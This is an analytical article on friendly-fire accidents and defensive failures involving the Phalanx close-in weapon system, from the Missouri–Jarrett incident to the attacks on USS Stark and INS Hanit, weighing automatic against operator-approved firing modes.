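The one accident in which the gun was certainly in automatic mode happened in the last days of the Gulf War. The battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi positions on and around the coast of Kuwait, with the frigate USS *Jarrett* among her escorts. The *Missouri* launched chaff as a decoy, the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at it, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

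The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* describes the damage. The *Jarrett* was two to three miles off the *Missouri*'s port side. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer, the second in command, estimated that four rounds struck the ship, above the deck where Japan had surrendered in 1945. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then. All but one bounced off and left dents, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

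The US Department of Defense and The War Zone, a military news site, disagree about when this happened. The department says it happened during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile.

The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms on the same day. Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles at about 4:52 a.m. One soon fell into the sea, and the *Gloucester* shot down the other. The *Missouri*'s crew switched her four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but they didn't fire. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx didn't fire either, because the missile was outside its engagement envelope.

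According to The War Zone, the *Gloucester* had left by that afternoon and another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, was with the group. Iraqi troops blew up an oil well ashore. The *Exeter*'s crew saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. The *Missouri* launched chaff, which came down between her and the *Jarrett*. The *Jarrett*'s gun, already in automatic mode, locked on and fired.

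The War Zone's version is more likely. It describes two separate episodes, which would be easy to merge in memory because the *Missouri*'s crew launched countermeasures and braced for a hit both times. The Pentagon's account comes from a study of exposure to depleted uranium, a dense metal used in some American ammunition. Its investigators mainly needed to know whether anyone might have breathed uranium dust, so the order of events mattered less to them.

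If the gun fired during the morning attack, the stray burst was a side effect of a defense that the ships needed at that moment. If it fired in the afternoon, there was no missile, and a lookout's honest mistake led one ship to launch chaff, which caused another ship's gun to shoot at her.

According to the Department of Defense, the gun "malfunctioned" for "some reason", but the account doesn't name a broken part. The gun may instead have followed its engagement rules, which test whether an object is approaching, could hit the ship and is moving at a speed within set limits.

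Chaff launched from the *Missouri*'s port side would have flown toward the *Jarrett*. The *Missouri*'s own guns would not have engaged it, because it was moving away from them. But it would have been approaching the *Jarrett* on a course that could reach the ship, so it could easily have passed the first two tests applied by the *Jarrett*'s gun.

Speed is harder to explain, because chaff that has spread out drifts with the wind at perhaps 10 meters per second, and any sensible minimum speed for targets should exclude it. Chaff moves much faster just after launch, though, and the gun might have started tracking it then. The cloud could also have confused the radar, because it returns echoes from many places at once. If the radar detected the far side of the cloud on one sweep and a point 100 meters nearer on the next, two-thirds of a second later, the computer would calculate a speed of 150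 meters per second. Good radars have ways of rejecting such false tracks, but there is no public record of how well this one did so.

If the chaff did pass all three tests, the gun worked as designed, and "malfunction" is the wrong word. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A navy can repair a broken part and return the gun to automatic mode. But if chaff can satisfy the gun's targeting rules, every gun of that type has the same flaw, and captains need to avoid automatic mode when a nearby ship may launch chaff in their direction. That is difficult in a missile attack, when escorts stay close to the ship they protect and all the ships launch chaff.

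According to The War Zone, the Navy described the damage to the *Missouri* as "superficial" in a statement it released six and a half months after the war's air and ground campaign ended.

### USS *Lake Erie*, May 1994

The Phalanx aboard the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* accidentally fired two rounds while the ship was berthed in Pearl Harbor and sailors were testing the firing circuit during routine maintenance. The gun was pointing toward Aiea, a community on the hills above the harbor. The Navy believed the rounds landed in the mountains behind Aiea, but searchers never found them.

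The rounds contained depleted uranium, so the Navy informed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence PNO-II-94-025* (1994), issued the day after the firing, gives the time as about 1:30 p.m. on 5 May. Each round held 70 grams of depleted uranium, and the Navy had received no reports of injury or damage. *Pearl Harbor gunfire elicits Navy probe* (Kakesako, 2001) gives the date as 4 May, but this newspaper article appeared seven years later, so the NRC notice is better evidence.

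According to Kakesako, a Navy investigation that took nearly a year found that two petty officers had not followed the procedure for checking the gun after the ship test-fired it at sea on 23 March. They left two rounds inside, where they stayed for about six weeks. The same two sailors then failed to follow the maintenance procedure in port, and the gun fired.

The Navy called this human error and reduced both sailors in rank, though it later reinstated one. Kakesako's *Navy says M-60 machine gun was accidentally fired from USS Nimitz* (2001), published five days after the first article, reports that they were only reprimanded. The earlier article is probably more accurate because it is more specific.

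The sailors would have prevented the accident if they had done either of the two checks properly. The gun's software played no part, since there was no target to judge and no decision to fire. The accident was similar to one in which someone cleans a rifle without checking the chamber. The rounds left the barrel at more than a kilometer per second and flew over a town.

### JDS *Yugiri*, June 1996

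On the afternoon of 4 June ship's time (3 June in Hawaii), the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack jet, during the Rim of the Pacific exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the destroyer's two Phalanx guns.

The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the fullest account of the accident involving the Japanese warship *Yugiri*. The U.S. Navy jet approached from the ship's left at 700 feet and 340 knots under a clear sky, towing a target about six feet long and covered in radar-reflecting material. The crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire at the target. Instead, a Phalanx gun fired on the jet at 50 rounds a second. The jet's engines caught fire, its hydraulics failed and it began to spin.

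Both aviators ejected, and a motor launch from the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander William Royster, needed surgery for cuts to his face. The bombardier-navigator, Lieutenant Keith Douglas, had scrapes and soon returned to duty.

Officials at first suspected that the gun had malfunctioned. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quotes a Japanese defense official who thought mechanical failure might be to blame. Others in Tokyo said that the gun's programming should have prevented it from shooting down the plane, and that something had gone wrong with it. The two countries stopped the ships from using live ammunition until an investigation was complete. This temporary halt is the clearest documented change to firing practice after any of the five accidents.

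In October, Japan's Defense Agency published a different conclusion. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position. The inquiry also blamed the captain for not noticing the mistake, and both men faced discipline.

The length of the tow cable helps to show how serious the error was. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 meters long. At 340 knots, or 175 meters per second, the target would have followed the jet by:

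4,000 m ÷ 175 m/s ≈ 23 s with the long cable

100 m ÷ 175 m/s ≈ 0.6 s with the short one

The long cable is far more plausible. With a 100-meter cable, a jet flying toward the ship would have been almost in line with the target, and a crew would be unlikely to agree to tow a target for live rounds that way.

With the long cable, the crew can run the exercise simply and safely by holding fire until the jet has passed over the ship and is flying away. The gun then does not engage the jet because it is receding. The target is still some 4 kilometers away, far beyond the gun's effective range, so the crew loses no firing time by waiting.

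If the gun fired while the jet was still approaching, the jet would have been the only thing it could usefully shoot at. With the jet 1.5 kilometers from the ship, the towed target would have been about 5.5 kilometers away, at the limit of how far the bullets can travel. Some accounts suggest instead that the radar locked on to the target and that the lock then moved up the cable to the jet. Even so, the jet would have had to be in range when the gun fired, and the officer was supposed to make sure it was not.

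The gun's programming was unlikely to protect the jet. A towed target has the same speed and heading as the aircraft towing it, so no speed limit could have excluded the jet while still allowing the gun to engage the target. The gun also does not recognize IFF replies. Only the timing of the order, or a block on firing in the jet's direction, could have kept the aviators safe.

Published accounts don't give the gun's mode. The gunnery officer's order may have fired the gun directly, as in manual mode, or it may have released the gun to fire by itself. Either way, the officer decided when to fire without knowing which object the gun would hit, and the machine determined the target.

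Since then, Phalanx has gained infrared and video cameras, mainly for shooting at boats. The War Zone notes that they also let the crew see what the gun is aiming at, which would have shown the *Yugiri*'s crew a jet instead of a six-foot target. This helps an operator who has time to look at the picture before firing, but does little for a crew that has put the gun in automatic mode.

### Which accidents automatic firing explains

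A fair test is to ask whether the accident would still have happened if a person had to approve each shot.

| Accident | What set off the firing | Main cause | Would approving each shot have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antrim* | Planned exercise, mode unknown | Drone on a path that led to a crewed ship | No |
| *El Paso* | Planned exercise, mode unknown | Another ship in the line of fire, and possibly a second burst at a falling drone | Only if there was a second burst |
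| *Jarrett* | Automatic mode | Gun took chaff for a target, with a ship behind it | Possibly |
| *Lake Erie* | Test of the firing circuit | Rounds left in the gun | No |
| *Yugiri* | An officer's order | Order given too early, while the jet met the gun's rules | No, because a person gave the order |

Of these accidents, the *Jarrett* case is the one that automatic firing explains best, but an operator might have made the same mistake. If the gun had been in manual mode, the operator would have heard that a missile was coming, then seen the system recommend firing at something between the *Jarrett* and the *Missouri*. After a real attack that morning, and with only seconds to respond, many operators would have pressed the button. An operator who knew that the *Missouri* had just launched chaff would have been more likely to hold back, so a quick warning from the *Missouri* might have helped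 as much as switching to manual mode.

In the *El Paso* case, a person watching the drone fall could have chosen not to order a second burst or, with quick reactions, cut it short. The *Iwo Jima*'s position would still have made the exercise dangerous, because the first burst could also have hit the ship.

The *Yugiri* case is the hardest to classify. An officer ordered the gun to fire, so the firing was not strictly automatic, but automatic target selection made the order so dangerous. A gunner aiming by eye at a target miles behind a jet could hardly have hit the jet by mistake. Phalanx hit it because the order came some seconds too early and the gun engaged the first suitable object it found.

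People can also mistakenly decide to shoot down a friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* destroyed an American F/A-18 with a missile, and the Navy's investigation blamed the commanding officer's decision to fire, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

In four of the five Phalanx accidents, the most useful precaution was one that could have been taken well before the gun fired. The Navy could have sent the *Antrim*'s drone on a course that missed her and kept the *Iwo Jima* out of the line of fire. The *Lake Erie*'s sailors could have emptied the gun in March, and the *Yugiri*'s officers could have waited for the jet to pass. The *Jarrett*'s crew had no such easy precaution, because they were at war and could not choose when the alarm would come or where the *Missouri*'s chaff would fall.

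## USS Stark and INS Hanit: ships hit while their defenses were on standby

In most of the accidents from 1983 to 1996, a gun fired when it should not have. The American frigate USS *Stark* and the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* were hit by missiles that their Phalanx guns did not fire at. Thirty-seven sailors died aboard the *Stark* in 1987 and four aboard the *Hanit* in 2006. After both attacks, officers explained that automatic defenses can endanger friendly aircraft. The danger is real, but it explains less of what happened than they suggested.

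### The attack on the *Stark*, 17 May 1987

Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Persian Gulf to attack shipping. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. The *Stark* was patrolling in international waters, outside the war zones the two countries had declared.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack for the Navy. The Department of the Navy (2018) released a copy of his June 1987 report under a freedom of information request. The opinions are blacked out, but most of the minute-by-minute chronology is readable.

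The first warning came about an hour before the attack. An American radar plane had spotted an Iraqi aircraft, and the destroyer USS *Coontz*, in port in Bahrain, relayed its position. The *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the aircraft when it was still some 200 nautical miles away. At 8:15 p.m. he stopped in the combat information center and told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief to watch it closely. Moncrief was the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons when the captain is elsewhere. Brindel then went to the bridge, where the crew was testing the engines at full power.

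The table follows the Navy's chronology. Some of the distances come from the U.S. Naval Institute and from Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based on a book about the attack.

| Local time | Iraqi aircraft | Aboard the *Stark* |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 p.m. | Flying south | The Phalanx operator leaves his console to go to the toilet |
| 8:58 | 70 nautical miles away | Radar picks up the aircraft; the captain has just gone to his cabin |
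| 9:03 | 43 nautical miles away | A petty officer asks to radio a warning, and Moncrief answers "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | Turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 9:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 nautical miles | A lookout reports a bright light on the horizon; Moncrief notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | Fires the second missile at 15.5 nautical miles | The crew radios two warnings, and a sailor leaves to arm the chaff launchers |
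| 9:09 | About 10 nautical miles away | The first missile hits, and the second hits 20 to 30 seconds later |

Both missiles were French-made Exocets. The Los Angeles Times gave their speed as 600 miles per hour, or 268 meters per second, so the first one was in the air for about two and a half minutes:

41,670 m ÷ 268 m/s ≈ 155 s

The second missile, fired from closer range, took about 107 seconds to arrive. A joint American and Iraqi inquiry found that the pilot fired the missiles 70 seconds apart and that they hit 25 seconds apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987). The distances in the table imply a gap of 22 seconds between the hits, so the two accounts agree closely.

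The Iraqis said their pilot had relied on radar alone, in the dark, and believed the ship was inside the Iranian war zone. Cooper's *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* disputes the official view that the aircraft was a Mirage F1 fighter, though the crew faced the same two missiles either way.

### What each defense was doing

The Navy's investigators found that the Phalanx stayed in standby during the entire attack and that neither Moncrief nor the senior fire-control technician switched it even to manual mode. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the crew put the gun in standby at 9:08, which would mean it had been off until then. The Navy's finding is better evidence because its investigators took testimony from the crew.

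The man who should have been operating the gun was away from his station. He also ran one of the ship's two fire-control radars, which track a target precisely enough to aim weapons at it. The senior technician had let him leave and, at 9:04, sent another sailor to find him. The operator had not returned when the missiles hit.

No one was on duty at the weapons control officer's post either. The ship's second in command, who had come to discuss an administrative matter, was sitting in the chair. Moncrief ordered an ensign to take over the console, but the first missile was already on its way by the time the ensign asked the second in command to get up.

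Chaff might still have helped the Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, chaff blooms within seconds and can work even when a ship launches it very late. A sailor asked permission to arm the launchers only at 9:08. He armed them in about 45 seconds, but nobody fired them.

The *Stark* also had a receiver that could detect the radar in a missile's nose. Its operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. He may therefore have missed a real warning, but investigators could not determine whether the receiver had identified the missiles.

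One fire-control radar locked on to the Iraqi aircraft only in the last minute. According to Navy Matters, an officer ordered the other radar to track the aircraft and learned that the ship's own structure blocked its line of sight.

### Why the gun was not in automatic mode

Brindel said the reason was the danger to friendly aircraft flying low. At the same press conference, three days after the attack, he said that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, and that he was in the command center at the time. The Navy found instead that the gun was in standby and that Brindel came out of his stateroom after the first missile had struck. He later told congressional investigators that he had been in his quarters.

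His reason for avoiding automatic mode was sensible, as the *Yugiri* incident showed nine years later when the ship's gun hit the wrong aircraft. But it was a reason to choose manual mode, which protects friendly aircraft as well as standby does and can also warn the crew. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that in manual mode the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm in time for the crew to fire.

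A Phalanx in automatic mode would also have posed little danger to this aircraft. At 9:02 a petty officer told Moncrief that it would pass about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometers) from the ship. The Phalanx opens fire at roughly half that distance, so it would not have fired if the pilot had flown as the crew expected. If he had come much closer, the crew would have had good reason to worry about him. Other aircraft might have been at greater risk, because Iraqi jets flew over American ships every day.

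Industry sources suggested setting the gun to engage only objects moving as fast as a missile, but that would have done little to protect fighters.

Commanders in the Gulf were under pressure not to shoot at the wrong aircraft. In an interview reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), Brindel said that an American ship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims, he thought in 1985, and that superiors drilled the story into every captain. The Navy could not immediately confirm it. Even if the story is true, it has more to do with long-range missiles than with a close-in gun, because an airliner cruising at 10 kilometers is far above a Phalanx's reach.

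The same superiors had also warned of an attack. In February, a briefing officer told the *Stark*'s officers that a deliberate strike on an American ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Messages sent on 14 and 16 May described recent Iraqi attack flights in the central Gulf, and Brindel attended a briefing about them the day before his ship was hit. The rules for using force included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew had the authority to prepare its weapons and had heard why it might need them, but it did not expect this aircraft to fire, because hundreds of similar flights had passed before it.

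### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

The *Stark*'s close-in gun might have stopped the missiles if it had not been on standby, but the ship's heading made that less likely. Both missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the gun was near the stern, behind the superstructure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missiles were near the limit of the gun's firing arc and possibly along the edge of its blind zone.

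The crew could have cleared the gun's view by turning the ship 60 degrees to the right, which would have put the missiles directly off the left side. At one degree per second, a cautious assumption for a frigate, the turn would have taken a minute. Moncrief noticed the aircraft's change of course at about the time of the first launch, so he still had time to turn, but the *Stark* held its course.

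Her gun had also intermittently failed one of its routine tests, and technicians later traced the fault to a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrel's elevation. Brindel knew about the failures but didn't report them, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an emergency setting and that a replacement part was on order. The crew had last test-fired the gun to check its calibration eight weeks earlier, on 22 March, and the next check was overdue. Some of the crew wrongly believed that they could do the check only in an approved gunnery area.

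These faults might have mattered less than they seem to, because closed-loop spotting can correct a steady error in aim, but an intermittent fault is harder to correct in the few seconds available.

There is no evidence that the gun's radar detected either missile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, a Phalanx searches even in standby. If so, the lack of a known alert suggests that the superstructure was blocking the radar's view. But nobody was at the console, so an alert might have gone unseen, and its apparent absence is weak evidence about what an automatic gun would have done.

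If the gun had been working and had a clear view, it could have dealt with two missiles. Firing at 50 rounds a second as the first one closed from 3.7 kilometers to 500 meters, it would have used about 600 of its 990 rounds. It would then have had more than ten seconds before the second missile came within the same distance, and enough ammunition to fire for eight more seconds.

To protect the Stark, its Phalanx gun would have had to break up the missiles well away from the ship. The first Exocet did not explode, but the Navy's investigators judged that it did more damage than the second, which exploded. Each missile brought about 300 pounds of unburned propellant into the crew's sleeping quarters, and the first carried its burning fuel deeper into the hull.

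The House Armed Services Committee concluded that the *Stark*'s crew could have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out. That seems right, and trials off Puerto Rico three days before the attack support it. In those trials, a sister ship's sensors sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets. On the course the *Stark* was steering, automatic mode alone offered a poor chance of avoiding a hit. Turning the ship as well would have made the chance fair, but the crew would have turned only if it thought an attack was coming.

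### The *Coontz* and the court-martial that did not happen

On 14 May, three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage approached the *Coontz*. When it was 39 miles away, the ship's crew radioed the pilot and asked him to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put an anti-aircraft missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, so its defenses were not tested.

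It does show that a crew in the same waters could get ready without shooting at anyone. The *Stark* could have acted even sooner, because her petty officer asked to send a warning when the Iraqi aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, farther out than the aircraft the *Coontz* challenged.

The aircraft turned toward the Stark more than four minutes before the first hit, and the radar operator tracked it the whole time. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel by arguing that he had only about 60 seconds, from the moment radar might have picked up a missile, to accept against all experience that an attack was under way and switch his defenses to automatic. Sixty seconds is a fair estimate for that interval, but it leaves out the time when the aircraft was already heading toward the ship.

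A Navy spokesman quoted by Thompson in *Frigate's weapons turned off?* said that a Phalanx with its power up could fire within five seconds, while one that was off needed five to six minutes. If the gun was off, the *Stark*'s crew would have had to start it at about 9:04 to have it ready in time, before the pilot had done anything threatening.

The Navy's review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, reprimanded them instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Brindel retired at a lower rank, which reduced his expected pension by about $100,000, and Moncrief resigned without a pension. The Navy handled the second in command's case separately because the allegations against him were less serious.

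Kelso said he was lenient because the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had not considered hostile, because both men had shown great courage in saving the ship, and because a long trial would have added to the families' grief. These reasons did not excuse the state of the ship's defenses, and both officers accepted responsibility in writing. In the report it published in October, the Navy described a "total collapse" of the *Stark*'s ability to fight.

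### The attack on the *Hanit*, 14 July 2006

Two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the *Hanit* was helping to blockade the Lebanese coast, about 16 kilometers off Beirut. Around 8:45 on a Friday evening, while her crew was eating or preparing for the Sabbath meal, a missile struck near the helicopter deck at the stern. It started a fire and killed four sailors: Tal Emger, Yaniv Herschkowitz, Shai Atias and Dov Sternshus. Another missile from the same attack sank a small merchant ship farther out.

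The *Hanit* was equipped with extensive missile defenses. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute soon after the attack, Norman Polmar listed 64 Barak missiles, which intercept incoming missiles at short range, a Phalanx gun, jammers, and more chaff and decoys for her size than any other warship. *Committee* (Kessner 2006) cites sources who said that any one of her "four rings of defense" could have defeated the missile if that ring had been on and working properly.

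The navy did not expect a missile of this kind. It thought the danger zone reached about 6 kilometers from the shore, just beyond the range of an anti-tank missile that Hezbollah was known to have, so the *Hanit* seemed safe at 16 kilometers. Military intelligence officials said they had told the navy in 2003 that Hezbollah might have radar-guided anti-ship missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post. On the morning of the attack, an officer acting on a "gut feeling" raised the possibility again, and senior officers on the ship dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

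The explanation for the idle defenses changed over the following months. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the navy first said, the day after the attack, that it had not turned on the automatic interception system because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, and that it would have done so if it had known about the missiles. Polmar also attributed the decision to Israeli air activity, but wrote that the captain made it.

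In November a committee under Brigadier General Nir Maor found instead that one of the ship's officers had switched off some of its defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, as Greenberg reported in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. One of the main radars for finding aircraft and missiles also had a fault that the crew had not reported to the captain. According to Greenberg's *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident*, published the following January, the same junior officer had also shut down this radar. The navy said that he had acted without malice and sincerely believed the ship was in no danger.

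The two explanations could both be true if they refer to different decisions. One of Kessner's sources thought it understandable that the captain had not kept the systems "on full auto" with Israeli aircraft overhead and no known missile threat. The captain may therefore have required human approval for each shot, and the junior officer may later have turned the systems off. As on the *Stark*, concern for friendly aircraft would explain why the defenses were not automatic, and the belief that nobody would attack would explain why they were off.

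Fatigue may also have contributed. The ship had a crew of about 55, and only the captain and the second in command were normally career officers. Israel designed such ships to go out, fight and return quickly, but a blockade kept them near full alert for days.

### What the Barak and the Phalanx could have done

Most of the evidence about the deactivated systems concerns the Barak missiles. The Jerusalem Post named the Barak as the system the officer turned off, and Yaakov Katz repeated this when the navy disciplined the officer. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* quotes a Defense News report that the officer had put "active defense systems" on standby. That phrase might include the Phalanx, but none of these reports gives the gun's setting.

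Having its defenses on standby probably made no difference to the INS *Hanit*. In *Attack on INS Hanit!*, Carlson used photographs of the damage to reconstruct the missile's path, and concluded from the direction of a gash in the deck that the missile came from directly astern. The ship's superstructure stood between the missile and the Phalanx gun, so Carlson argues that the gun could not have fired even in automatic mode. The Barak missile system would have had a brief chance to intercept, but only in automatic mode.

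The light damage led to a long dispute about which missile had hit the ship. The Chinese-designed C-802, also built in Iran as the Noor, has a 165-kilogram warhead that should have wrecked a ship of this size. Some analysts therefore suggested it was the much smaller C-701, which has a 29-kilogram warhead. Polmar suspected that a C-802 had struck without exploding properly.

Carlson makes a strong case that the missile that hit the Hanit was a C-802 that worked as designed but struck a large crane on the helicopter deck. It exploded less than a meter above the deck, so much of the blast went into the open air. The television-guided version of the C-701 could not have found the Hanit at night or reached it. A radar-guided C-701 could have done both, but only a C-802 had the range to hit the merchant ship, and a single launcher with C-802s explains both hits.

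Whichever type of missile hit the *Hanit*, it flew at 80 to 90 percent of the speed of sound and would have covered 16 kilometers in under a minute. The *Stark*'s crew had more than twice as long. Nobody aboard the *Hanit* could have noticed the launch, found the officer who had switched off the Barak, and turned the system back on in time.

The head of the Israeli navy, David Ben Ba'ashat, argued that the missile would have hit even if every system had been on. Two other Israeli ships had detected it, but their crews mistook it for returning Israeli jets. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it conflicts with the committee's view, as reported by The Jerusalem Post, that the navy should have prevented the hit. His argument still has some force, because if a person had to approve the shot, the *Hanit*'s crew would probably have made the same mistake as the other two crews.

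It is a weaker argument against automatic mode, because an automatic Barak would not have needed anyone to recognize the object as a missile. But the same evidence shows that this mode would have been dangerous. Trained crews mistook the missile on their instruments for a friendly jet, so a system set to fire at that track might well have fired at a real friendly jet on another evening.

The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, reprimanded the head of naval intelligence, the commander of the *Hanit*'s class of ships, and the ship's captain, who was barred from holding a combat post in his next assignment. The electronics officer who had turned off the Barak lost his post and could no longer serve on ships. No admiral was punished, and one senior officer complained to Greenberg that the navy's commander "came out clean".

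### The price of each setting

Automatic mode protects a ship from an attack that nobody expects, and it exposes friendly aircraft to the gun on every day when no attack comes. A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worth making. Let *p* be the chance in a given month that a missile arrives without usable warning, and *q* the chance that a friendly jet flies into range and passes the gun's tests. Suppose that automatic mode stops half of such missiles, that a hit kills 37 people as it did on the *Stark*, and that shooting down a jet kills two. Automatic mode then saves lives on balance if

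0.5 × 37 × *p* > 2 × *q*, or *q* < 9.25 × *p*

So automatic mode is the better choice unless friendly jets stray into danger more than about nine times as often as missiles arrive. The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the loss of the ship and the political consequences of shooting down another country's aircraft. But the choice depends heavily on *p*, which a captain can only guess. In the Gulf in 1987, Iraqi jets flew over American ships daily and had never attacked one until the night in May when a jet hit the Stark. An officer who took *p* to be almost zero before then would reasonably have kept the gun out of automatic mode.

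Manual mode spares friendly aircraft and keeps the gun's radar searching, but it works only if someone is at the console and prepared to believe what it shows. The *Stark*'s operator was away from his seat, so a gun in manual mode would have defended the ship no better than one in standby, unless someone else had heard the alarm and known what to do.

A crew can also switch to automatic when danger appears, as the battleship *Missouri*'s crew did during the missile alarm of February 1991. That crew was at war, knew that Iraq had anti-ship missiles on the coast, and had people watching for them. The *Hanit*'s crew was also at war but did not expect anti-ship missiles. Somebody has to foresee an attack to change the setting in time, so this approach does not work against a surprise attack.

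Navy Matters proposes reversing the default, so that in a war zone the gun stays in automatic mode and the crew switches it to manual only when an identified friendly aircraft has permission to approach. It accepts that this would occasionally mean losing a pilot. The *Stark*'s gun would then have been in the right mode, but the superstructure would still have stood between it and the missiles. The rule would have been much harder to apply off Beirut, where Israeli jets were constantly returning from raids and the *Hanit*'s crew would have kept the gun in manual mode much of the time anyway.

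A senior Israeli officer who had read the committee's interim findings similarly told Greenberg, in *IDF source*, that the *Hanit*'s defenses should have been on regardless of the intelligence. Halutz ordered commanders to work from strict assumptions about the enemy whenever they lacked precise information.

Assuming that an approaching aircraft is hostile can also kill people. In July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*, the captain of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. He gave the order himself, so automatic firing was not the cause. Brindel, who had left the Navy by then, said the memory of the *Stark* had probably played a part in the decision.

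## Small boats and drones: when an operator picks the target for Phalanx

The missiles that hit the *Stark* and the *Hanit* were fast enough to count as targets under Phalanx's rules. A small boat can do as much damage without qualifying as a target. In 2000, two suicide bombers brought a skiff alongside the destroyer USS *Cole* during a fuel stop in Yemen and set off hundreds of pounds of explosives, killing 17 sailors and wounding 39, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. On radar, the skiff would have looked like any of the many small boats that move slowly around a harbor.

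An obvious remedy is to lower the gun's minimum speed until boats count as targets. The other two tests would then have to separate attackers from everyone else, and at low speed they can't. One asks whether the object is getting closer, which is true of any ferry on its way in. The other asks whether it could turn to hit the ship. Take a boat at 20 meters per second, about 40 knots, that can turn at half the acceleration of gravity. On the turning-circle geometry used earlier for missiles, its radius is

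(20 m/s)² ÷ 4.9 m/s² ≈ 82 m

A boat more than twice that distance away, or about 160 meters, could therefore reach the ship from any approaching course, so every approaching boat passes the test at any useful range.

Slow drones raise the same difficulty. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at perhaps 50 meters per second, and so do many light aircraft. A minimum speed low enough to include the drone would also include a private plane heading for a coastal airfield. A hovering helicopter or a floating mine fails the first test at any speed setting because it isn't approaching.

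### What Block 1B added

The Navy's remedy was Block 1B, a version of Phalanx with an infrared camera on the side of the mount. According to the U.S. Navy fact file, the frigate USS *Underwood* received the first one in 1999, the year before the attack on the *Cole*. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes stabilization that keeps the picture steady as the ship rolls and an automatic video tracker that follows an object and measures its direction so the gun can aim. Together with the camera, these make up the "surface mode", which also covers slow and hovering aircraft. The camera helps the radar against some missiles too.

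Leonardo DRS's *Phalanx Thermal Imager* (2012), a data sheet for the camera, gives a fair idea of what the operator has to go on. The detector has 640 by 480 picture elements, and the operator can adjust focus and contrast and switch between a wide and a narrow view. The narrow view is 2 degrees across. At 2 kilometers that covers about 70 meters of sea, so each picture element spans 11 centimeters at best:

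2 × 2,000 m × tan 1° ≈ 70 m

70 m ÷ 640 ≈ 0.11 m

A boat 3 meters wide, seen head-on, would be 27 pixels across, and a person aboard about five. The operator could tell a speedboat from a fishing trawler but probably not a rifle from a fishing rod. At 500 meters the image is four times as sharp, but by then most of the available time has passed. The image is also thermal, so it doesn't show the colors of a flag or hull.

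Official descriptions only outline how Phalanx divides the work between operator and machine. An archived U.S. Navy fact file says that Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, while a "man-in-the-loop system" handles small fast boats, "small terrorist aircraft", helicopters and mines. The National Research Council also lists the camera and tracker as man-in-the-loop. Raytheon's *Last line of defense* says that Block 1B's control stations let operators "visually track and identify targets before engagement". So the machine steadies the picture, follows the object and aims the gun, while a person decides what the object is and whether to fire.

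In manual mode, the operator only accepts or refuses the missile target that the Phalanx computer proposes. When the target is a boat, the operator has to make the selection that the computer would otherwise make using its engagement rules.

Human control is the published practice, but the sources don't establish that the software would prevent automatic fire at a boat. The current fact file still ties the automatic functions to missiles and high-speed aircraft, but it no longer includes the phrase "man-in-the-loop". Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a Raytheon briefing that the Navy cleared for release, lists "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" as options for Block 1B as a whole, without saying which apply to boats. The UK Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy* (2012) describes the gun in the same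 sentence as "fully automatic" and as run by a trained operator.

Martin's briefing also lists Phalanx's trial targets, including a jet ski, 18- and 35-foot boats, boats moving at 50 and 80 knots, several helicopters and a swimmer. The gun fired at some of these but may only have tracked others, presumably including the swimmer.

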